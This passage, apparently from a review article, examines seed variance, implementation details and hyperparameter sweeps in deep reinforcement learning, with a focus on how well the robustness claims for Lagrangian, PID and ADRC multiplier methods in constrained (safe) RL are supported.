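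They then repeatedly drew two random groups from 42 runs of one DDPG configuration. With five runs per group, the bootstrap test found a false difference about 10% of the time and Welch's test slightly more than 5% of the time, when both rates should have been 5%. A significant difference between two halves of the same ten runs, like the one Islam and colleagues reported, would therefore occur by chance in roughly one in ten to one in twenty splits, and the usual tests only modestly understate this risk. The risk grows when researchers make many comparisons or choose which to report.

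Missed differences were more common. Two versions of DDPG that explore in different ways had returns of 3,523 and 4,905 with five seeds each, but the difference was not significant under Welch's test. Colas and colleagues calculated that the test had a 51% chance of missing a true gap of that size. With ten seeds the gap was significant. The standard deviations also changed, from 1,341 and 990 to 1,086 and 1,454, reversing which version varied more. Colas and colleagues therefore advise at least 20 runs in the pilot study that estimates the spread, and more seeds in the main experiment than the formula prescribes.

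A year later, *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Statistical Comparisons of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) repeated the exercise on a larger scale, training SAC and TD3, two successors of DDPG, 192 times each on HalfCheetah. It also simulated scores from normal, skewed and two-peaked distributions. It raised the minimum for the bootstrap test from 20 runs to 50 and set a minimum of 10 for the permutation test. When one method had normally distributed scores and the other had skewed scores with a larger spread, tests that compare means gave about 10% false positives even in large samples, and tests that compare medians did worse. The paper examined only differences in the mean or median, and states that it left out other criteria, such as a method's lowest performance.

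### Small details in the code

Henderson and colleagues had shown that implementations of the same algorithm differ. In *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) investigated which details were responsible. The standard PPO code contains at least nine features that the original paper leaves out or barely mentions. For example, it divides rewards by a running standard deviation, normalises observations, initialises the network in a particular way and lowers the learning rate during training. Any of these could also be used with TRPO. The team therefore built PPO-M, which is PPO without the extras, and TRPO+, which is TRPO with them. They trained at least 80 agents for each estimate, whereas Islam's and Henderson's teams had used five runs per setting. The brackets in the table give 95% intervals.

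| Variant | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO (with extras) | 3,292 [3,157, 3,426] | 2,513 [2,391, 2,632] | 806 [785, 827] |
| PPO-M (without) | 2,735 [2,602, 2,866] | 2,142 [2,008, 2,279] | 674 [656, 695] |
| TRPO+ (with extras) | 3,050 [2,976, 3,126] | 2,466 [2,381, 2,549] | 1,030 [979, 1,083] |
| TRPO (without) | 2,791 [2,709, 2,873] | 2,043 [1,948, 2,136] | 586 [576, 596] |

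On Hopper, the extras add 371 points to PPO's return and 423 to TRPO's, while switching between the algorithms changes the return by at most 99. Ordinary PPO includes the extras and ordinary TRPO does not, so someone comparing the two would credit PPO's update rule with a 470-point gain that comes mostly from the extras. Engstrom and colleagues also removed the clipping step that defines PPO and searched for the best combination of extras. This version matched PPO on Humanoid but scored 13% lower on Walker2d.

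They conclude that the choice of algorithm has no significant effect once the extras are the same, but their results do not fully support this. With the extras on, PPO leads TRPO+ on Walker2d and TRPO+ leads PPO by 28% on Humanoid, and the intervals do not overlap in either case. Part of the Humanoid lead may come from tuning, because they searched over the extras for TRPO+ but kept the published ones for PPO. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) has a section titled "Implementation Dominates Algorithmic Innovation". The experiment supports the narrower claim that, for two closely related algorithms on three tasks, the largest effect of the extras exceeded the largest effect of the update rule.

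### A quarter of a million agents

Andrychowicz, Raichuk and colleagues (2020) put more than 50 design choices into one codebase for *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?* and trained over 250,000 agents on five MuJoCo tasks. They sorted the choices into eight groups, sampled all the choices within a group at random and held the rest at a good base setting. They ran each configuration with only three seeds and used the median as its score. To compare two values of a choice, they took the 95th percentile of the scores of all configurations with each value, which is roughly what a user could expect after trying 20 configurations.

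This design can use few seeds per configuration because every value of a choice appears in many configurations, so much of the noise averages out. Random sampling within a group also picks up interactions that single-parameter sweeps miss. But the 95th percentile describes the best few configurations, so a choice that fails in most configurations and excels in a few would look good. This makes the measure a poor test of robustness.

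Some of the largest effects came from details that papers rarely mention. Smaller starting weights in the last layer of the policy network raised performance on Humanoid by 66%. Normalising the observations was crucial on every task but Hopper. Normalising the value function (the network's estimate of future return) was crucial on HalfCheetah and Humanoid but significantly hurt performance on Walker2d, where Engstrom and colleagues had found a related form helpful. Andrychowicz and colleagues suspect an interaction with another feature that they had switched off. They also found that tanh was the best activation function and ReLU the worst, whereas Henderson and colleagues usually found ReLU or a variant of it best.

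In one of the eight experiments, Andrychowicz and colleagues used Lagrange multipliers to enforce constraints that keep the policy sufficiently random or close to a reference policy. The constraints helped only on HalfCheetah, where the gain hardly depended on the threshold. The researchers infer that the gain came from the penalty's high initial strength, before the multiplier had adjusted. These constraints applied to the policy itself, not to safety costs. Still, in any multiplier method, a starting value that few papers discuss may account for a benefit that readers would attribute to the constraint.

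### What later work confirmed, and whether practice improved

Later work supports the finding that differences in code affect results. *On the Mistaken Assumption of Interchangeable Deep Reinforcement Learning Implementations* (2025) reports significant differences in nine games even among the high-performing implementations of PPO. It also reports that replicating an earlier study with a different implementation of the same algorithm reversed that study's outcome.

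Seed noise does not explain all differences between methods. *Beyond Success Rates* (2026) measured seed variance in offline goal-conditioned learning, where an agent learns from a fixed dataset how to reach specified goals. Averaged over methods and configurations, the variance in success rate on four tasks was between 0.0025 and 0.0043, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 5 to 7 percentage points. That was too little to explain the main differences between methods in how many configurations worked. The variance was probably low because the data are fixed. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a lucky or unlucky start changes the data the agent collects next.

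Seed variance is now a standard part of teaching deep reinforcement learning. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, cites Henderson and colleagues and warns that "a single lucky seed is not evidence". Published practice has changed more slowly. According to Colas and colleagues, every deep reinforcement learning paper that Henderson and colleagues reviewed used five seeds or fewer. Among recent papers, *CIG* (2026) uses five seeds and *XQCfD* (2026) uses ten. Both report an interquartile mean with bootstrap intervals, as Agarwal and colleagues recommended in 2021. These are only two examples, but they suggest that the way papers summarize results has improved more than the number of seeds they use.

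*SoK* (2026) reviewed 66 papers that use deep reinforcement learning for cybersecurity and found that 38 do not discuss multiple runs or variance, 6 discuss them partially, and 22 analyse variance over several runs. *What Broke & Why* (2026), on using reinforcement learning to refine trained models, calculates that detecting a gain of two percentage points would take about 99 seeds per method at the spread it measured, and adds that "almost nobody runs a hundred seeds". *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) trained 50 seeds of every variant, though three of its five variants store their values in tables instead of neural networks and should take little compute to train.

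### What carries over to constrained problems

The basic warnings about seeds and tasks also apply to safe reinforcement learning, and experiments on safe benchmarks have measured the effects of both. In a twenty-seed experiment, Tomilin and colleagues found that the spread between runs was modest on some tasks and very large on others, as Islam and colleagues had found for HalfCheetah and Hopper. Constrained problems also differ from unconstrained ones in three further ways that call for changes in method, but there is less evidence about these.

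With a cost limit, a small random difference between runs can change whether a method is judged feasible. In the comparison on SafetyPointCircle1 by Spoor and colleagues, the PID multiplier had a mean cost of 23.4 with a standard deviation of 6.6 between runs. If these are the true values, the costs are normally distributed and the limit is 25, the average of five runs exceeds the limit 29% of the time. Two teams that each trained this configuration with five seeds would then have a 41% chance of disagreeing about whether it is feasible. Under the ranking rule of Ray and colleagues, the feasible result would rank above the infeasible one whatever the returns were. For the gradient update, with a mean cost of 19.9 and a standard deviation of 7.7, the chance of disagreement is 13%. These probabilities are calculated from measured means and standard deviations. A direct measurement would repeat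 the random splits of Colas and colleagues on constrained runs and count how often the feasibility verdict changes.

A researcher who tests both return and cost at the 5% level, and reports whichever differs, can have a false positive rate of almost 10%. Separate averages for return and cost don't show whether the runs with high returns were the ones that exceeded the cost limit. A plot of return against cost, with one point per run, would show this.

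In unconstrained training, all runs of a configuration pursue the same objective, but in a Lagrangian method the seed can affect the objective itself, because the objective contains a multiplier, λ, that depends on the costs each run happened to incur. For example, two runs might start at λ = 0 with a multiplier learning rate of 0.01 and a cost limit of 25. If, by chance, one averages a cost of 60 over the first ten updates and the other averages 40, their multipliers reach 3.5 and 1.5. If the first run then settles at a cost of 20 and the second at 25, the multipliers take another 40 updates to become equal. Until then, the first agent trains under a heavier penalty and may avoid places where it could have learned the task.

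The loop pushes cost back towards the limit, so it may narrow the spread in final cost while widening the spread in return. If costs oscillate, two runs that are equally good on average can look different at the last checkpoint only because they are at different points in the cycle.

So far, only indirect measurements support the argument that the multiplier amplifies early differences between seeds. Ji and colleagues observed oscillations on navigation tasks. In the comparison by Spoor and colleagues, a different multiplier update coincided with a tenfold difference in the spread of returns, although one or two failed runs could account for it. A researcher could test the argument directly by training the same configuration with an adaptive multiplier and with λ fixed at its typical final value, using enough seeds to compare the two spreads.

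Code details may affect results through the same loop. The scaling argument of Stooke and colleagues implies that if a constrained version of PPO divides the reward by its running standard deviation but leaves the cost unscaled, the multiplier's effective learning rate changes with that deviation. The size of the effect depends on the code and the task. Henderson and colleagues hoped for algorithms that set their own hyperparameters, so that comparisons would depend less on tuning. A Lagrangian method sets its own penalty weight, but it adds two new hyperparameters, the multiplier's learning rate and its starting value.

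Rare failures require the greatest change in statistical method. Andrychowicz and colleagues used the median of three runs to reduce noise, but the median also hides failures. If one run in ten fails, the median reflects a failure in fewer than 3% of configurations. This suits a search for good design choices but not a safety claim, because a physical robot would incur the damage of every failed run, including those that the researcher later discards. That is a judgement about what matters rather than an experimental finding, but the statistical uncertainty can be calculated exactly. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* notes that when all 50 seeds succeed, the 95% interval for the success rate still begins at 92.9%. By the same formula, when every seed succeeds, the interval includes failure rates of up to 16% with 20 seeds, 28% with ten and 43% with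 five.

*SoK* recommends reporting conditional value at risk, the average over a chosen share of the worst outcomes. If this is computed across ten training runs, the worst tenth is a single run, and its cost will vary greatly from one set of ten to the next. With so few seeds, reporting the cost of every run gives readers more information.

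## The robustness claims and the sweeps behind them

The best-known robustness claim for a Lagrangian method comes from the paper that introduced PID control of the multiplier. Each point in its main sweep is an average of four runs, which can reveal a large effect but will usually miss a moderate one. The strength of the evidence from such a sweep also depends on which settings the researchers varied, which outcome they measured, and whether they tested the rival method over the same range. The published sweeps differ in all these respects, although the papers describe their results in similar words.

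### The sweep over the integral gain

Stooke and colleagues used four Safety Gym tasks, with cost limits in parentheses: PointGoal1 (25), CarButton1 (50), DoggoGoal2 (50) and DoggoButton1 (200). On each task they varied the integral gain K_I from about 10⁻⁴ to above 10⁻¹, with the proportional gain K_P at 0, 0.25 and 1. At K_P = 0 the controller is the plain Lagrangian rule, so they tested the baseline over the same range of K_I as the new method. They chose the gains by hand to show that the method is easy to tune.

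Their outcome was the violation summed over training,

C = Σₖ max(0, costₖ − d),

where k counts the policy updates. If the limit is 25 and the cost takes the values 40, 32, 26 and 20, the sum is 15 + 7 + 1 + 0 = 23. Overshoot and oscillation both raise C. Return does not enter it, and a low C does not guarantee that the final policy is feasible.

Noise also raises C. Each update uses 13,312 simulation steps, or about 13 episodes, so the measured cost fluctuates even if the policy stays the same. Suppose the true cost is exactly at the limit and the measurements are normally distributed around it with a standard deviation of 10. The measurements then exceed the limit by an average of about 4 per update, counting those below the limit as zero, and C grows as fast as it would under a steady violation of 4 without noise. A flat stretch in a plot of C against K_I may partly reflect this noise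 floor.

On DoggoGoal2 under the plain rule, a larger K_I made the oscillations in cost smaller and faster until they disappeared, but it also lowered the return. With proportional control, most oscillations shrank to the noise level for K_I above 10⁻⁴, and returns stayed fairly high for K_I below 10⁻¹. On all four tasks, proportional control reduced C for K_I below 10⁻¹. Above that value, the integral term dominated and proportional control no longer reduced C.

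A lower curve can widen the safe region without being any flatter. Suppose a user accepts any K_I that keeps C under some threshold. If proportional control lowers C at every K_I, then every value that was acceptable under the plain rule remains acceptable, and others may become acceptable. A method that halved C at every K_I would widen the acceptable region, but C would be just as sensitive to K_I in proportional terms.

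Return sets the upper limit of the region. On DoggoButton1, Stooke and colleagues compared K_I = 10⁻³, with and without proportional control, to K_I = 10⁻¹ without it. The large integral gain controlled the cost but made the multiplier swing between extremes and lowered the final return. Proportional control at the moderate K_I damped most of the cost oscillations with a much steadier multiplier. On DoggoGoal2, they also plotted final return against C, with one point for each K_I. Proportional control reached combinations of high return and low violation that the plain rule did not reach at any K_I. This is their most convincing comparison because it includes the baseline at its best setting.

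On these four tasks and at these limits, proportional control therefore reduced average violation during training over a range of about three orders of magnitude in K_I. Stooke and colleagues describe the gain in robustness as significant, but they report no statistical test and mention no intervals in the text or captions. They also held out no tasks for testing after the tuning. The sweep leaves out the derivative gain K_D. They demonstrate separately that derivative control slows a rise in cost, for example on PointGoal1 after the limit jumps from 10 to 35 during training. However, they warn in their analysis that the derivative term may be prone to instability, so a sweep would be most informative for K_D.

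### What the reward-scaling test adds

In a separate experiment, Stooke and colleagues tested whether one set of gains can work for tasks with different reward scales. They multiplied the rewards of PointGoal1 by 0.1, 1 and 10 and trained with K_I = 0.001 and K_P = 0.1. Learning differed greatly between the three versions without their gradient rescaling, but the learning curves were nearly identical with it. They report similar results in other environments and with other controller settings, including DoggoGoal2 under integral control alone.

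This test is also effectively a small joint sweep. Larger rewards act like smaller gains, so the three unscaled runs correspond to (K_I, K_P) pairs of (0.01, 1), (0.001, 0.1) and (0.0001, 0.01). Part of the difference between them is harmless, because λ has to settle at a different value in each. Even so, the result suggests that the tolerance to K_I in the main sweep depends on holding K_P at a suitable value, and that the method is less tolerant when both gains are wrong by the same factor.

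The test is also an easy case for transfer between tasks, because its versions of PointGoal1 differ only by a constant factor. Real tasks also differ in hazards, robots and how strongly cost and return conflict. The main K_I sweep ran without the rescaling, so it does not show whether rescaling would have brought the good ranges of K_I on the four tasks closer together.

### A policy learning rate that follows the multiplier

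Chen, Onyejizu and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, address a different setting, the learning rate of the policy. As λ grows, cost weighs more heavily in the objective, and a step size that suited a small λ can become too large. On CarRun, a task from the Bullet-Safety-Gym benchmark, they held λ fixed and found that a learning rate of 0.0006 worked better than 0.0003 at λ = 1 and worse at λ = 5. They therefore let the learning rate depend on λ through one of two formulas:

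- InvLin: H₁/(λ + H₂)
- InvQua: H₁′/(λ + H₂′)²

The formulas minimise two bounds on the error of a policy update. The derivation assumes that the Lagrangian is strongly convex, which roughly means bowl-shaped, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this is not generally true in reinforcement learning. H₂ and H₂′ are the same quantity in the derivation, a ratio of two smoothness constants of the task, but H₂ is 3 and H₂′ is 6 in the experiments, so in practice both are ordinary hyperparameters.

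They used these values on four tasks with two base algorithms, five seeds and a cost limit of 10. With PPO-Lagrangian, the adaptive rates beat all four constant rates they tried on two of the tasks and roughly matched the best constant rate on the other two. This supports the claim that one setting works on several tasks, since it was compared with the best of four constant rates on each.

The robustness test used only CarRun. Chen and colleagues multiplied H₁, H₁′ and a constant learning rate of 0.00025 by eight factors from 0.2 to 4, and ran each setting five times. The table summarises the eight mean returns and costs under each rule.

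| Rule | Range of mean returns | Standard deviation across settings | The same without factor 0.2 | Settings with mean cost within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 421–545 | 41.5 | 19.0 | 5 of 8 |
| InvLin | 502–548 | 15.7 | 12.4 | 4 of 8 |
| InvQua | 510–548 | 14.9 | 14.2 | 5 of 8 |

Return varies less under the adaptive rules, but most of the difference comes from the smallest factor. InvLin's return there is 81 points higher than the constant rate's, too much for seed noise to explain easily (t = 3.7, if the reported ± values are standard deviations). The constant rate at that factor is 0.00005, and training was probably far from finished. InvLin also sets a higher learning rate than the constant rule whenever λ is below 1, and InvQua does so whenever λ is below about 1.75. Some of the apparent robustness may therefore come from a higher learning rate early in training. At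 their best settings, the three rules differ in return by little more than 1%.

The cost figures are too noisy to show whether the rules are robust or sensitive to the learning rate. Across the eight settings, the mean costs have a standard deviation of 3.4 to 4.2, depending on the rule. The spread between runs of one setting averages 7 to 8, so means of five runs would scatter by 3.2 to 3.5 even if the learning rate had no effect on cost. Judgments about which rules stay within the cost limit are also fragile. At the reference setting, Chen and colleagues rank InvLin first because it is the only rule within the limit, with a mean cost of 9.98 and a standard deviation of 6.0.

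They varied H₂ and H₂′ by only 20% in each direction. Since λ cannot be negative, this changes the InvLin learning rate by at most 25% and the InvQua rate by at most 56%, compared with a twentyfold range in the test of H₁. Similar returns over such a narrow range provide little evidence about sensitivity. Chen and colleagues call the method fairly robust to all five of its hyperparameters, but they kept the other three, the PID gains, at the software's defaults throughout.

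### ADRC-Lagrangian: better than the baseline, but not flat

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, replace PID control with active disturbance rejection control (ADRC), another technique from control engineering. It adds a moving target and an observer. The target r starts at the current cost and glides towards the limit at a speed set by c_r. The observer, with gain ω, estimates the combined effect of everything the controller does not model, and the controller compensates for it. Once the observer's estimate is written out, the multiplier becomes

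λ = (k_ap + ωk_ad)·e + ωk_ap·∫e + (k_ad + ω)·ė − r̈,

where e is the cost minus r, ė is the rate of change of e and r̈ is the acceleration of the target. In effect this is a PID controller that follows a moving limit.

Zhang and colleagues derive a lower bound for ω and argue that it removes the trial and error of PID tuning. The bound depends on properties of the task that are unknown in advance, so the algorithm estimates them during training from ratios of successive changes in cost and keeps the largest ratio. When two successive costs are almost equal, the denominator is close to zero, so a single noisy measurement could set the gain. The user still has to choose k_ap, k_ad and c_r.

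They varied these three settings on RacecarGoal, with a cost limit of 25. The main outcome was the violation rate, the percentage of training episodes whose cost exceeded the limit.

| Algorithm | Setting varied | Violation rates, in order of the values | PID baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | c_r = 0.05, 0.1, 0.15, 0.2, 0.25 | 34.4, 33.1, 52.9, 49.0, 62.8 | 79.3 |
| PPO | k_ap = 0.01, 0.1, 1 | 20.4, 33.1, 70.0 | 79.3 |
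| TRPO | c_r = 0.05, 0.1, 0.15, 0.2, 0.25 | 34.0, 29.1, 31.3, 40.7, 38.5 | 44.6 |
| TRPO | k_ad = 0.01, 0.1, 1 | 39.1, 38.3, 28.6 | 44.6 |

Every value gives a lower violation rate than PID, and Zhang and colleagues take this as evidence of robustness. The result supports a claim about ranking on this task, but it does not show that performance changes little, because the violation rate for PPO more than triples as k_ap rises from 0.01 to 1. The best value of k_ap is also the smallest they tried, so the optimum may lie outside the range. The ranking has an exception on another of their measures, the average size of a violation, which was 9.12 with k_ad = 0.1 and 7.04 for PID.

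The abstract reports up to 74% fewer violations, 89% smaller violations and 67% lower average cost. These figures match the comparison with PID in the best cell of the sweep, PPO with k_ap = 0.01. With the default k_ap of 0.1, the violation rate falls by 58% in the sweep. In the main comparison, which uses the default and five seeds, it falls from 72.3% to 47.1%, a reduction of 35%. The standard deviations there are 25.0 and 21.6, so t is about 1.7 and p about 0.13. The PID baseline used OmniSafe's default gains in every comparison, so the headline figures compare the best of several ADRC configurations with a single PID configuration.

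The violation rate is also a stricter standard than feasibility, which concerns only the average cost. On the Hopper velocity task with TRPO, PID control averaged a cost of 24.4 and exceeded the limit in 39% of episodes. ADRC averaged 12.0 and exceeded it in 1%, but its return was 25% lower. Both were feasible, and neither dominates the other under Ray and colleagues' rule. The sweep tables for RacecarGoal omit return, so readers cannot tell how much of the safety gain came from more cautious behaviour.

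### Sweeps on one seed

In *Seeing Before Colliding* (a different paper from the one with the repeated FormulaOne runs), Tetteh and Fleming (2026) trained racing agents with extra reward and cost signals from a frozen image-and-text model. In one version, the multiplier follows the usual Lagrangian rule. To see how that version responds to the cost limit, they trained it once at each of three limits, 15, 25 and 35, using seed 42 each time.

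| Cost limit | Return | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 63.8 | 42.5 |
| 25 | 63.8 | 40.7 |
| 35 | 63.9 | 46.5 |

Tetteh and Fleming conclude that the return does not depend on the limit and that the method violates the constraint at every setting. The row for a limit of 25 matches the three-seed average they report elsewhere, so the table may combine that average with two single runs.

The same three seeds give a standard deviation of 0.3 for return and 6.1 for cost, so the two conclusions are not equally well supported. If 0.3 is about right, a difference of 0.1 between two single runs is consistent with a true change of up to about one point of return, which is less than 2%. For cost, the difference between the limits of 15 and 35 is 4.0, with a 95% interval from −13 to 21 even if 6.1 is exactly right. That interval includes 20, the change expected if the cost followed the limit perfectly.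 The violation at a limit of 15 is clearer, because the cost exceeds the limit by 27.5, more than four standard deviations. However, the repeated runs in their other paper differed far more in return, so a spread estimated from three seeds may be too small.

They also varied the number of text prompts for the image-and-text model, again with one seed. The return was 42.1 with one prompt of each kind, 48.4 with four and 48.9 with eight, and they chose four. They later recalibrated part of the full method and ran it with five seeds, which gave a mean return of 31.8 and a standard deviation of 12.2. With that much variation between seeds, a six-point difference between single runs is weak evidence that four prompts are better than one.

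In a third test, Tetteh and Fleming changed the wording of the prompts and ran three seeds for each version. The rate of episodes with a cost above four times the limit changed by at most 5 percentage points, about as much as it varied between seeds. They infer that the method is not narrowly tuned to one phrasing. But on the three environments in this test, their method differed from PPO-Lagrangian by only −2.5, +5 and −2 points, so rewording could eliminate any of these differences without changing the rate by more than 5 points.

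In their driving simulator experiments, five runs of one configuration with different seeds on the hardest setting ended with multipliers between 0.10 and 0.93. The run with the lowest multiplier had an unusually low cost at the start, and λ never recovered. In testing, 55% of its episodes exceeded four times the limit. The run with the highest multiplier had an unusually high early cost, and its return collapsed. This is more direct evidence that chance events early in training can affect the final multiplier, although it comes from only five runs. Starting λ at 0.5 instead of 0.001 lowered the overall rate of episodes exceeding four times the limit from 31% to 25%, but the 95% interval for the change ran from a 26-point reduction to an 11-point increase. A sweep of the starting value with one seed could therefore have favored either value.

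### The claims side by side

The table lists what each sweep varied and how it treated the method it was compared with.

| Source and hyperparameter | Range | Tasks | Runs per setting | Spread reported | Settings given to the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stooke and colleagues: K_I, at three values of K_P | about 10⁻⁴ to above 10⁻¹ | 4 | 4 | none mentioned | same range of K_I |
| Stooke and colleagues: reward scale | 0.1 to 10 | PointGoal1, with others in the appendix | not stated | none mentioned | same gains, without rescaling |
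| Chen and colleagues: H₁ and H₁′ | 0.2 to 4 times the reference | 1 | 5 | ± for each mean | constant rate, scaled by the same factors |
| Chen and colleagues: H₂ and H₂′ | 0.8 to 1.2 times the reference | 1 | 5 | ± for each mean | no baseline in this test |
| Zhang and colleagues: c_r | 0.05 to 0.25 | 1 | not stated in the main text | none | OmniSafe defaults only |
| Zhang and colleagues: k_ap and k_ad | 0.01 to 1 | 1 | not stated in the main text | none | OmniSafe defaults only |
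| Tetteh and Fleming: cost limit | 15 to 35 | 1 | 1 | none | the sweep is of the baseline |
| Tetteh and Fleming: number of prompts | 1 to 8 of each kind | 1 | 1 | none | no baseline in this test |

Of the four papers, only the oldest swept its main hyperparameter on more than one task, and only two varied the baseline's settings together with their own.

### The case for small sweeps

Researchers can defend small sweeps because larger ones take much more compute. In the main experiment of Stooke and colleagues, each additional value of K_I requires 48 runs (four tasks, three values of K_P and four seeds), and a run on DoggoButton1 lasts 40 million steps. Using sixteen seeds, enough to detect a gap of one standard deviation, would raise the 48 runs to 192. Tetteh and Fleming needed about 22 hours on a data-centre GPU for each racing run, so five seeds at each of their three cost limits would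 have taken about 330 hours.

This defence does not apply to every paper. Chen and colleagues report that a run on CarRun takes less than three minutes, so they could have repeated their whole 24-configuration H₁ sweep on 20 seeds in less than a day. Their other three tasks take between about two and seventeen minutes per run, so sweeping those was also feasible.

The other defence is that results pointing the same way on several tasks are unlikely to be luck. This can be checked with a sign test. If proportional control had no effect, it would do better on each task with probability 1/2, and on all four with probability 1/16, or 0.06. The two-sided p-value is 0.125. Agreement across four tasks therefore misses the usual 5% threshold, and a two-sided test needs at least six tasks to reach it. If one of the four tasks went the other way, the one-sided p-value would be 0.31.

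That calculation counts each task once, which is right for judging whether a fifth task would show the same benefit. It also treats the four tasks as a random sample, although the researchers picked them and two use the same robot. The independent tests in the next section are more direct evidence of whether the benefit extends to other tasks. For judging only whether proportional control helped on these four tasks, comparisons at different values of K_I also count, because each involves new runs. If proportional control lowered C at three values of K_I on every task, all 12 comparisons would agree, which has a probability of 1 in 4,096 under pure chance.

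A single run also provides more evidence about oscillation than about final performance, because it has time for many cycles. Stooke and colleagues plotted individual runs on DoggoButton1 at limits of 50, 100, 150 and 200. At K_I = 0.01, the cost oscillated under the plain rule, and adding K_P = 1 damped it at all four limits. Seed noise is therefore unlikely to explain their main finding, even without intervals. It is much less certain how large the improvement is and whether it extends beyond these tasks.

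Counting agreements is less informative when the comparisons share a baseline. In the c_r sweep of Zhang and colleagues, ADRC beats the same PID figure at all five settings with PPO, and a second PID figure at all five with TRPO. An unlucky set of PID runs would favour ADRC in five comparisons at once, so the ten agreements provide much less evidence than ten independent ones would.

Their main experiments provide better evidence of this kind. With default settings and PPO, ADRC had a lower violation rate than PID on all twelve tasks (two-sided sign test, p = 0.0005). With the off-policy algorithm DDPG, it was lower on only seven of the twelve. Some rows are labelled CarPush in the main text and CarGoal in the appendix, and two of these also have the baseline labels swapped, but ADRC has the lowest rate in each of these rows under either labelling. The PPO result is strong evidence that the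 default ADRC settings reduce violations relative to the default PID gains across these tasks. But the sign test does not measure how much either method's violation rate changes with its settings, so it cannot show that ADRC is insensitive to them.

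## Independent tests on other tasks and cost limits

The researchers who ran the sweeps so far chose the tasks, cost limits and range of settings themselves. Outsiders have less reason to choose tasks that suit a method, but also less reason to tune it well. When a claim fails in an independent test, the claim may have been too broad, or the testers may have used poor settings.

### Constrained Policy Optimization on Safety Gym

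Achiam, Held, Tamar and Abbeel introduced Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) in 2017 and ranked it above a primal-dual method. CPO adds the constraint directly to TRPO's policy update, so users do not have to choose a multiplier learning rate. Two years later, in an early reversal, Ray and colleagues found that simple Lagrangian versions of PPO and TRPO matched or beat CPO on the 18 constrained Safety Gym environments, using three seeds per environment.

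Achiam is an author of both papers, so the test was not fully independent. If anything, this makes the result more believable, because he had no obvious motive to make CPO look bad. With three seeds, a comparison in a single environment can reliably detect only gaps of about three standard deviations or more, so the finding depends on agreement across environments.

Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, later compared CPO with TRPO-Lagrangian on other tasks and cost limits, using five seeds and 100 test episodes per policy. They reused the implementations that Ray and colleagues had released. On a task with a two-link robot arm and a limit of 10, both methods kept the average cost within the limit but exceeded it in some episodes. On a double pendulum with a limit of 40, both learned to favour the task from some starting positions and safety from others. Their average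 cost met the constraint, but individual episodes varied widely. Neither method clearly performed better.

Simple Lagrangian methods are less competitive against newer methods. Tomilin and colleagues compared eight algorithms, not including CPO, on 24 combinations of task and difficulty level, and counted how often each had the highest return among the feasible methods. P3O, which raises a penalty coefficient whenever the agent violates the constraint, ranked first eight times, and FOCOPS, which limits the size of policy updates, ranked first six times. PPO-Lagrangian ranked first twice and its PID version once. However, PPO-Lagrangian was feasible in 96% of the combinations, more than any other method.

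### PID control with TRPO

Sootla and colleagues also gave TRPO-Lagrangian a PID-controlled multiplier. Training improved somewhat, especially in stability, but final performance was similar. They attribute this to PID control addressing a different problem from theirs. Their method aims to keep every episode within the cost limit, whereas a Lagrangian multiplier responds to the average cost, however it is updated.

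The choice of limit is another possible explanation. In their Safety Gym experiments, Sootla and colleagues set the limit to the average cost of ordinary TRPO, which ignores safety. An agent that maximises return alone would then roughly meet the limit, so the multiplier would stay near zero and two ways of updating it should give similar policies.

A comparison with five seeds per method would also miss most differences smaller than two standard deviations, so "similar" here does not mean the methods were shown to be equivalent. Still, the result is compatible with the 2020 sweep, which measured violations during training rather than final return.

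### Training with the multiplier held fixed

*An Empirical Study of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues, 2025) examines how much the multiplier λ matters by training PPO agents with λ fixed at 25 values on each of four Safety-Gymnasium tasks. The tasks are Circle, Goal, Button and Push, all with the Point robot at difficulty level 1. Each value had ten seeds and 10 million steps. Spoor and colleagues averaged return and cost over the last 5% of training and plotted both against λ. They estimated the best multiplier, λ*, as the value where the cost curve crosses the cost limit of 25.

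The best multiplier, λ*, differed between tasks. It rose from Circle to Goal to Button, which Spoor and colleagues regard as increasingly complex, then fell on Push, the most complex of the four. The return dropped above λ*, so only multipliers near λ* gave a high return within the cost limit. Spoor and colleagues did not rescale rewards, so part of the difference between tasks may come from their different reward scales.

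They also report that return rose almost in a straight line with cost, which helps explain why fixed multipliers are hard to choose. Suppose the best return available at an average cost c is

J_r = a + bc − (k/2)c²,

where k measures how quickly extra risk stops paying off. The agent maximises J_r − λ(c − d), so it chooses c = (b − λ)/k. An error of 0.1 in λ therefore shifts the cost by 0.1/k. With b = 1 and k = 0.02, the right multiplier for a limit of 25 is 0.5, and λ = 0.4 gives a cost of 30. With k = 0.002, the right multiplier is 0.95, and λ = 0.85 gives a cost of 75. As k approaches zero, the trade-off becomes a straight line and no fixed λ can hold the cost at 25. The agent either takes all the risk available or none.

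The same model shows why the good range of the multiplier's learning rate η can differ between tasks. If the policy adapted fully between updates, the gradient rule would multiply the violation by (1 − η/k) each time. The violation shrinks only if η is below 2k, and it changes sign at every step if η is above k. Both thresholds are a tenth as large for a task with a tenth of the curvature. Real policies adapt slowly, so these thresholds are not predictions for Safety-Gymnasium. Borkar's 2005 convergence proof, which Spoor and colleagues cite, similarly requires the multiplier to move more slowly than the policy.

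An adaptive multiplier updated by the gradient rule worked on four tasks without retuning. With η = 0.035 and a starting value of 0.001, it matched the result at λ* on Circle and Goal and achieved a higher return than λ* on Button and Push. The comparison on Push is less certain because training had not fully converged there.

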